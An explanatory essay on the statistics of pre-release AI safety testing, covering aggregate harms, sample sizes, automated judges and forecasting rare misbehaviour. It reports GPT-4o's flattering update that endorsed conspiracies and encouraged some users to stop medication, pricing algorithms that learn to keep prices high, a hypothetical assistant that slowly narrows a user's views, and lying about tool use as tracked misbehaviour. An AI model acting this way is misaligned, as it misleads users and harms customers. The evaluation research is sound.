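# What testing before release can promise about AI harms that show only in aggregate

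## Harms that no single decision reveals

Some harms of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can be seen only by looking at many decisions together. Suppose an employer's screening program rejects 60 of 100 job applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another. An investigator who reads the 60 rejected files may find a plausible reason for every rejection, such as a break in employment, a missing certificate or a lukewarm reference. If the program had rejected both groups at the lower rate, ten more people from the first group would have gone through, but the investigator could not tell from the files which ten. Any fault lies in the difference between the two rates. There may be none, because the groups may differ in their qualifications, or the gap may be due to chance, given the small numbers.

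An *aggregate-only harm* is a harm that belongs to a set of decisions and that no single decision in the set reveals. A *recognisable event*, by contrast, is a harmful output or decision that a competent reviewer could identify from that case alone. If a chatbot gives one user in a million usable instructions for making a poison, that answer is a recognisable event. It is hard to find because it is rare, but anyone qualified who finds it will know what it is. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of 1 million (the chance that it does is about one in ten). The remedy for such rare events is to search more, or more cleverly. Reading more files will not reveal the screener's gap unless somebody also tallies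 the decisions.

A harm can therefore be common and still be hard to see. If the gap in the screener is real, one group loses ten places in every hundred, which is not rare. Yet the ordinary routines of safety work are far better suited to the poison recipe. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) observe in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that people can copy a dangerous answer, inspect it, reproduce it and assign it to a team, whereas a gradual shift in a user's confidence may leave no comparable artifact. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the same reason for leaving some harms out of a study of AI incidents: the effects of overreliance on AI in education, or of AI companions on human relationships, rarely take the form of an incident.

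The line between recognisable and aggregate-only harms is not always clear. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, discuss the American system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. A doctor can diagnose myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in one patient. The evidence that the vaccine contributed is that myocarditis is reported more often than its normal background rate would lead us to expect. So the illness is recognisable in a single case, but the vaccine's part in it shows only in aggregate. AI systems produce the same mixture. If a screener logs an applicant's sex as its reason for rejection, that event is recognisable on its own, whatever the screener's overall rejection rates are.

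### Comparative, relational and cumulative harms

Aggregate-only harms take three forms, which differ in what an observer has to put side by side.

A *comparative* harm is a gap between groups, like the screener's. Discrimination law treats some such gaps as disparate impact. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) explains that individuals bear the harm, but accepted notions of fairness apply to aggregates, so a rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether the rejection is part of a pattern until other applicants' experiences come to light. The paper also notes that lawsuits over algorithmic discrimination often take the form of class actions even though individuals start them. To see a comparative harm, an observer needs the decisions on both groups, the number of applicants from each, and any legitimate differences between the groups that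 might explain the gap. For example, an observer can conclude little from 60 rejections without knowing that there were 100 applications.

The observer also has to choose which groups to compare, and that choice can hide the harm. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) objects that audits by broad categories such as race or gender assume that everyone in a category experiences harm in similar ways. In the vaccine case, for example, a single rate for all recipients concealed the raised risk of myocarditis among younger men. Developers of general-purpose models also may not know what decisions their models will inform. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give the example of speech recognition, which makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular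 English. In a courtroom, those errors can enter the official transcript and affect a judgment. A developer can measure the error rates before release, but the resulting disparity in judgments cannot arise until a court adopts the system.

A *relational* harm lies in how several systems respond to each other. Pricing is the standard example. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 when both charge a high price and 5 when both charge a low one, while a seller who undercuts an expensive rival earns 12 and leaves the rival with 3. In a single round, each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, notes that pricing algorithms can learn simple strategies that keep both prices high without anyone programming them to. Customers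 then pay a *supracompetitive price*, which is higher than the price they would pay if each seller responded independently to its rivals.

A single high price is not evidence of collusion, because costs may be high too. An observer needs the prices of competing sellers over the same period, a record of how each moved after the others did, and enough knowledge of costs and demand to estimate what independent sellers would have charged. There is some dispute about how much of this is necessary. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) builds on a proposal to audit sellers one at a time, with a statistical test on the data that a seller's algorithm generates in use. If that works, one seller's record can replace the whole market's, though it must still cover many decisions made in a market with rivals. Harms of this kind can also arise outside pricing. *Toward a Science of AI Agent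 Societies* (2026) cites experiments in which populations of interacting AI agents formed collective biases that nobody could trace to any individual agent, and concludes that making each agent behave well in isolation does not guarantee that the population will.

A *cumulative* harm builds up in one person over time. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, it learns which explanations the user accepts and supplies more of them, until the user finds alternatives harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system.

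In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two problems that a test of single replies can miss. The first is bad behaviour that appears only after several exchanges. A tester who continues the conversation long enough will see it, and may recognise it immediately. The second is harm that comes only from repetition, when each reply is benign on its own. This harm shows only in aggregate, and even a full transcript does not settle whether it occurred, because any change is in the user. Manipulative wording in a reply, for example, does not establish that the user's decision changed.

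To detect a cumulative harm, an observer therefore needs the history of the exchanges, measurements of the person's beliefs or habits before and after, and comparable people who used the system differently or not at all. The comparison group matters because using a chatbot may make someone more isolated, loneliness may lead someone to use a chatbot, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that once experiments on people have tied a particular pattern of replies to a particular effect, testers can look for the pattern alone. This lets a reviewer detect part of a cumulative harm from the text, but how reliably depends on the quality of the experiments.

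### What developers test before release

*Pre-deployment evaluation* means any test of a system before its release to users. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of questions or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. In expert testing, which is less formal, specialists use the system and report what strikes them. In a small user trial, often called an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups. Such a trial is a borderline case because it already exposes some members of the public to the system. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a sequence of such tests, including the informal expert sessions that the company's staff call "vibe checks".

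In April 2025, OpenAI's testing before release failed to stop a flawed update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that the benchmark-style tests generally looked good and the few users in the trial seemed to like the model, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. According to Interconnects, the trial tracked engagement time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. People tend to enjoy flattery, so measuring approval was a poor way to detect the problem.

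Each of these tests examines a *sample*, a limited number of cases that represent a much larger set. The tester uses the sample to compute a *rate*, the number of harmful cases divided by the *exposure*, which is the number of decisions, conversations or miles in which the harm could have occurred. Another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95 percent. For the screener, the observed gap is 10 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 points in the opposite direction to about 24 points. The 200 files are therefore compatible with anything from no gap to one more than twice the size observed, as well as a small gap in the opposite direction.

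*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the program's true rejection rates are 60 percent for one group and 50 percent for the other. A conventional significance test on 100 applicants from each group would detect the difference only about three times in ten, so failing to find a significant gap would be weak evidence that none exists.

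Adding test cases increases statistical power but does not correct an unrepresentative sample. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of users, inputs and circumstances that a system encounters in real use, and test prompts seldom resemble it. Williams and colleagues point out that developers usually pick prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Kaur does not treat the difference as a defect, and it is not one in a benchmark built to imitate attackers.

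If a harm occurs only on one type of request, and that type is almost absent from the test but makes up most of real use, a spotless test result puts no limit on the harm in use. To draw conclusions about use from a test, a developer needs what Kaur calls a linking assumption, which is some reason to believe that the test resembles the deployment in the respects that matter. This assumption is hardest to defend when the deployment involves other people. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, report that by December 2023 fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how humans interact with the system. For a pricing agent, the deployment also includes rivals' software, which the agent's developer does not control and usually cannot inspect.

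### Four strengths of promise

A *release claim* is a statement about a rate, gap or effect in use that a developer makes at release on the strength of tests. For example, from the test result "None of our 520 test prompts drew a harmful answer," a developer might make the release claim "Fewer than one in 174 of our users' requests will draw a harmful answer." According to Kaur, zero harmful answers in 520 independent trials puts the rate below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, with 95 percent confidence. Applying that rate to users' requests again relies on the linking assumption. Release claims come in four strengths, depending on how much they commit the developer to, and a test might support any of them.

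An *upper bound on a rate* is a developer's claim, made with stated confidence, that a harm will occur no more often than a given rate. Developers can bound a gap between groups or an average effect on users in the same way. Such a bound is easy to confuse with a claim about what a model can do, which is harder to establish. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites the view that evaluations can establish that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, since a tester may have failed to draw it out. That objection doesn't apply to a bound on how often something happens under described conditions of use, but it does apply if someone reads the bound as "the model cannot do this".

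In a *forecast of a rate*, the developer gives the figure it expects and accepts that the true rate may be higher or lower. The developer can check the forecast after release using the same measuring procedure, as Williams and colleagues did for several OpenAI models. Their largest error for one model, GPT-5.4, was a factor of 21, so it is risky to treat a forecast as an upper limit.

A *conditional promise* holds only in stated circumstances. An employer's supplier might promise that the gap in rejection rates will stay under three points if the applicants resemble last year's. A pricing firm might promise competitive prices against the specific rival algorithms it tested. Every bound and forecast depends on some condition, usually an unstated one. A conditional promise includes the condition so that others can check whether it still holds. That check requires records, and *When Compliance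 Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the beginning.

Sometimes tests cannot support any promise. Six weeks of trials cannot establish how users' judgement will fare after two years, nor can testing one agent alone establish how a market of them will behave. Li and colleagues warn developers against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use just because no sampled reply was unacceptable. For harms too rare for any feasible benchmark, Kaur similarly recommends that developers state that clean results cannot certify that category, and name the other evidence they are relying on. This statement leaves open whether the harm exists.

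## How many test cases a statistical claim needs

A developer who runs 3,000 test conversations without seeing a harmful reply has not shown that the rate of harm is zero. To work out what the clean run does show, suppose that every conversation has the same chance $p$ of producing a harmful reply, and that the conversations are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. The chance that one conversation is clean is $1-p$, and the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

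$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Thus, if no events occur in $n$ independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on their rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the *rule of three*.

For 3,000 clean conversations the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the system, the tests have not ruled out that 0.1 percent of them, or 100,000, will be harmful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn a measured failure rate into an expected number of incidents. Multiplying an upper bound, however, gives only a ceiling, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use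 upper bounds to be cautious can go wrong when they put them into further calculations. For example, a manager who hired enough staff to handle 100,000 harmful conversations would make that mistake.

The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Drug regulators require the same calculation for a side effect that no trial participant has suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A small number of tests without a failure proves very little. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59 percent chance of giving none on a 520-prompt benchmark.

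### Comparing two rates

An upper bound on one rate does not tell an auditor whether two groups fare differently. For that, the auditor has to estimate both rates, each with its own error, and the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates, $\alpha$ is the chance of finding a gap when none exists, and $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real one. The $z$ values convert those chances into distances on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. At 5 percent significance and 80 percent power they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The term in square brackets measures the noise, which is greatest when the rates are near 50 percent. The gap is squared, so halving it quadruples the number of cases needed. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations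 for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the formula to groups of unequal size.

| True rates | Noise term | Gap squared | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.49 | 0.01 | about 385 |
| 50% and 48% | 0.4996 | 0.0004 | about 9,800 |
| 1 and 2 per 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00000001 | about 235,000 |

The first row also fits the hiring screener, since rejection rates of 60 and 50 percent give the same noise and the same gap. An audit of 100 applicants from each group is about a quarter of the size needed. In the last row one rate is double the other, yet the comparison needs about 600 times as many cases as in the first row. This is because it depends almost entirely on the harmful events, and 470,000 cases would produce only about 70 of them, 24 in one group and 47 in the other.

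A developer comparing two versions of a model needs fewer test cases if both versions answer the same questions, because some questions are harder for both and that shared difficulty cancels out. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), this pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third, and the developer needs 969 independent questions to detect a difference of three percentage points.

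### Small groups, many comparisons and near-duplicates

Applicant pools seldom divide evenly. If the group that fares worse makes up a tenth of applicants, an auditor who takes applications as they arrive needs about 2,100 of them to detect the screener's ten-point gap, against 770 when the groups are equal in size. Some measures of fairness require even more data. For example, an auditor comparing how often the screener rejects qualified applicants from each group can't use the unqualified ones. Singh and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for a model that predicts income from American survey data, and needed about 1.6 times as many cases as for a comparison of overall rates.

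Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups. If one of them accounts for 0.5 percent of applicants, the auditor needs about 38,000 applications to detect a ten-point gap between that group and everyone else, and almost a million to detect a two-point gap. Upper bounds also weaken. If 3,000 tests without a failure are spread evenly over 40 groups, each group has 75 tests, and the rule of three gives it an upper bound of 4 percent. An auditor can recover some power by testing all the groups together. Khaziev, Casavant and colleagues (2019) did this in *Recommendation or Discrimination?* for a fashion search engine that might favour models of a particular skin tone. They note that the follow-up test for any one skin tone has less power than the overall test. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a system treats groups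 unevenly without being able to tell which group it treats worse. Singh and colleagues leave open how to share information between intersecting groups so that each needs fewer cases.

Testing many things at once also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer compares the old and new versions of a chatbot on 40 kinds of harm, each at 5 percent significance, and the versions are identical. On average, two of the comparisons will look significant, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 percent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. To keep 80 percent power at this stricter level, the developer needs about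 810 cases per version instead of the 385 needed for a single comparison. A developer who wants 40 upper bounds to hold simultaneously needs a similar correction. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.7, so 3,000 clean tests of each harm bound its rate at 0.22 percent.

Bonferroni is strict, and in safety work a missed harm may be worse than a false alarm. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. It uses p-values; a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The developer lists the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40 and so on. The developer then finds the last p-value that falls below its threshold and flags that result and all those before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002,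 0.003 and 0.004 and the rest exceed 0.05, Benjamini-Hochberg flags four harms and Bonferroni flags one. The basic version of Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the comparisons are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Neither correction, in its ordinary form, covers a developer who keeps checking live data and stops when a result looks significant.

These calculations are valid only if the cases are independent, and test prompts often come in families. A developer might write 120 templates and fill in each of them 25 ways to get 3,000 prompts. If a model handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely, so the later variants add less information. The usual adjustment divides the number of cases by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per family and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated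 to 1 for identical. With 25 variants and a $\rho$ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then give as much information as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to roughly 0.34 percent. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to 120 independent prompts and the bound is 2.5 percent. Kaur treats this adjustment as a first approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

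The effect can be large. Miller measured it on two reading-comprehension benchmarks in which several questions share a passage. On one, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error), so the questions gave only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. On the other, it added only 10 percent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checks how often an evaluation procedure reports a signal where there is none. It found no false signals in 20 independent components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 percent on the false-signal rate. Counting each component separately under each test condition would give 54 cases and a bound of 5.4 percent, but the paper bases its claim on the 20 independent components.

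Published results do not always let a reader calculate a rate in the right unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would face.

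### How far a car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, is the classic statement of the sample-size problem. It calculates how many miles automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

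That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20 percent, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have a 50 percent chance of demonstrating that they are safer. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would cover in about 500 years. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so demonstrating a 20 percent improvement in them would take less driving, 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

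Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, partly because they assume the human death rate is known exactly. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that the RAND model relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy makes little difference to the 11-billion-mile figure, because a test of that length would include about 99 deaths. It doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula. It does matter for cars that are far safer than human drivers, because testing them would involve very few deaths.

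Fatal crashes are easy to recognise, so the only difficulty here is that they are rare. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, and recommend simulation, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. A large commercial fleet covers the required miles much faster than 100 test cars, but by then the public is exposed to the risk, and the evidence depends on crash reports, which also contain errors.

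### Errors that remain in a large sample

The calculations so far deal with *sampling error*, the difference that chance produces between the rate in a sample and the rate in the population it came from. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many cases halve it. *Validity* is a separate matter of whether a test measures the harm named in the claim, in the population the claim covers. Suppose a screener's rejection rates for two groups differ by one percentage point among last year's applicants and by five points among this year's. A test on a million of last year's applications, half from each group, would give a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 points, roughly four points below the difference among this year's applicants.

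In that example the test cases come from the wrong population. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population, such as everyone who applies for loans in a lender's area, before they calculate a sample size. If they cannot sample from it at random, they should limit their conclusions to the population they did sample. They should also expect some people to decline to take part, and those people may differ from the rest. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* similarly treats the conditions of use as part of the claim, so "safe" is incomplete without a qualifier such as "in dry weather on these streets."

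A test can also use a measure that does not capture the harm. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o had this problem because it measured approval, and enrolling more users would not have fixed it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech and so produces precise but incomplete estimates. A comparison between models can also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* drew 9,000 responses from each of several models. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6 percent of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14 percent of the time. Drawing more responses would not settle whether gibberish should count as a failure.

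Finally, a system may change the population it is used on. Applicants who learn what a screener rewards will rewrite their CVs. If members of one group hear that the screener usually rejects them, some will stop applying, and those who persist may be the best qualified. The gap in rejection rates could then shrink while the harm to the group grows. A seller's pricing agent changes how rival sellers behave, and a chatbot may change what its users ask and how readily they believe the answers. A sample collected before release, however large, comes from the population as it was before the system could change it.

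### When tests cost almost nothing

Testing a language model costs far less than test-driving a car. A developer can send it a million prompts and have a second model, an *automated judge*, grade the answers. For many claims, this solves the problem of sampling error. If a million independent tests show no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 3 per million, or 300 in 100 million conversations. It also becomes practical to run the 235,000 cases per group in the table, or twice that number with a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons. A developer can also generate as many fictitious applicants from a small group as the audit needs, though whether they resemble real applicants is a question of validity.

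The number of prompts required still limits what testing can show. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 921,000 prompts without a failure to cut the odds that a model's failure rate is one in 100,000, rather than one in 200,000, by a factor of 100. For much rarer failures, the developer has to extrapolate from behaviour it can observe in tests.

The million tests must also differ enough. In one of Miller's examples, a developer compares two models on 198 questions and can detect a difference of 13.2 percentage points or more. Sampling ten answers to each question lowers this minimum to 7.5 points. Miller's formula implies that sampling more answers could not lower it below about 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 198 questions.

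Automated judges add an error that does not shrink as the number of answers grows. Messing had three judge models grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements over particular responses for another 17 percent. In a separate experiment with one judge and one wording of its instructions, intervals meant to capture the true value 95 percent of the time did reasonably well at 100 cases but captured it only 78 percent of the time at 2,000. The larger sample had narrowed the interval around an estimate that still depended on that one judge. Averaging over several judges helps. On the safety benchmark, using three judges and three wordings roughly halved the standard error. But Messing notes that only comparison with trusted labels can show which judge is accurate.

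This matters most when harm is rare. *The First Positive* describes a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it gives one false positive in 13,000 tests, only 4.9 percent of them do. Similarly, suppose a judge flags 1.5 percent of a million answers, and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 other answers that people have found harmless. Its false-positive rate is then probably between 0.5 and 1.8 percent, so the share of its flags that are genuine could be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) both propose ways to correct a judge's verdicts using a small set of answers with human labels. That set limits how precise the correction can be, and human labels are expensive.

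For recognisable events, more skilful testing can reduce the number of test cases needed. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would find a harmful answer in 90 percent of unsafe models and in 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure would provide equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. The campaign counts as one trial even if the expert running it sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

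Skilful searching helps less with harms that show only in aggregate, and the relevant trials may be slow or expensive to run. To learn whether a chatbot makes people more dependent on it, a developer has to follow people for weeks, and each person counts as one trial however many messages they send. Similarly, ten thousand prices set by two agents in one simulated market count as only one trial of whether those agents learn to keep prices high.

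## Forecasting rates of misbehaviour before release

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three limits what the developer can claim, and only more test cases will tighten that limit. To claim more, the developer needs another kind of information. Researchers, for example, measure how close the cases that passed came to failing, and use this to extrapolate to much larger numbers of queries. Developers can also use past requests, as OpenAI does when it takes what people asked the previous model and replays it to an unreleased one.

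### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query may draw a refusal today and a harmful answer tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A test that takes one answer per query can hardly distinguish a query that fails once in a hundred attempts from one that fails once in a billion, because both will usually come back clean. If users send $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

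$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce misbehaviour. The developer therefore has to estimate the highest probability of misbehaviour among, say, 100,000 queries after measuring only 1,000.

Jones and colleagues start by measuring the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query. They convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises, and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, under which the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

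$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points, extend the line to a larger $n$ and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) and the tenth highest is one in a million ($10^{-6}$). One answer to each query would almost certainly have produced a clean test. But going from the top 1 percent of queries to the top 0.1 percent has cut the exponent from 6 to 4, and on a straight line every further tenfold increase in queries cuts it by a third again. The highest probability among 10,000 queries would then be about $10^{-2.7}$, or one in 460, and among 100,000 queries about $10^{-1.8}$, or one in 60. (The real fit uses all ten points, where this example uses two.)

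To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small sets of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in large sets, for four versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth, so if the forecast was 1 percent, the true value was usually between 0.1 and 10 percent. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 queries, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which implies that the remaining 28 percent were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but tiny probabilities matter when a model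 receives many queries. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

All these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of queries but left changes in the kinds of queries to later work, noting that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. If one real query in 50,000 belongs to a type that the test never sampled, the ten highest test scores will not reflect it. They could check extrapolations only up to about a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would have required running a billion queries.

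### Estimating rare failures by steering a model

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation. If a query produces a failure once in 10,000 attempts, ordinary sampling needs about 10,000 answers to find one, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this also leaves little data for training a model to predict failures. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes much less computation, but it misses every other way of giving the same information.

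Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to count all the harmful answers with fewer samples. They first create an unsafe version of the model by *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state as it writes. The steered version gives harmful answers often. Each harmful answer then receives a weight that reflects how much less likely the original model was to write it. If $k$ is the number of answers, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of an answer under the original and steered models, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated risk is

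$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the steered model writes 1,000 answers, of which 500 are harmful, and it was 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those 500. Together they then count as a tenth of one answer, so the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is a tenth in 1,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, *importance sampling*, works well only if the steered model fails in the same ways as the original. If it mostly gives some other kind of harmful answer, a small sample may miss the original's failures.

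In tests on five small open models, the steered estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The brute-force results also show that single-answer tests can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but over 10,000 attempts per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

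The wording of a request also mattered a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent. A developer who precisely estimates the risk of one phrasing therefore learns little about how the model will respond to another. Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent, with good results. However, they had divided the requests at random, so the two sets were similar by design.

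Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need a second one, and periodically shifts sampling towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in failure. Either technique improves the developer's estimates for a given set of queries, but doesn't help predict which queries people will send.

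### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in service already has a large sample of real queries. Williams and colleagues use it for *deployment simulation*. They take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after each message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then freeze the grading instructions for every listed kind, have another model grade the replies, and record the share that fail as the forecast. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the failure rate with the forecast.

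The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 for disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the study, so there were 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the other three releases.

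Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome, and some of those were made after the model's release. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published analysis uses the April forecasts. The March forecasts, which are the closest to what a developer would have had when deciding whether to release, did not significantly outperform either of the simpler methods the team used for comparison.

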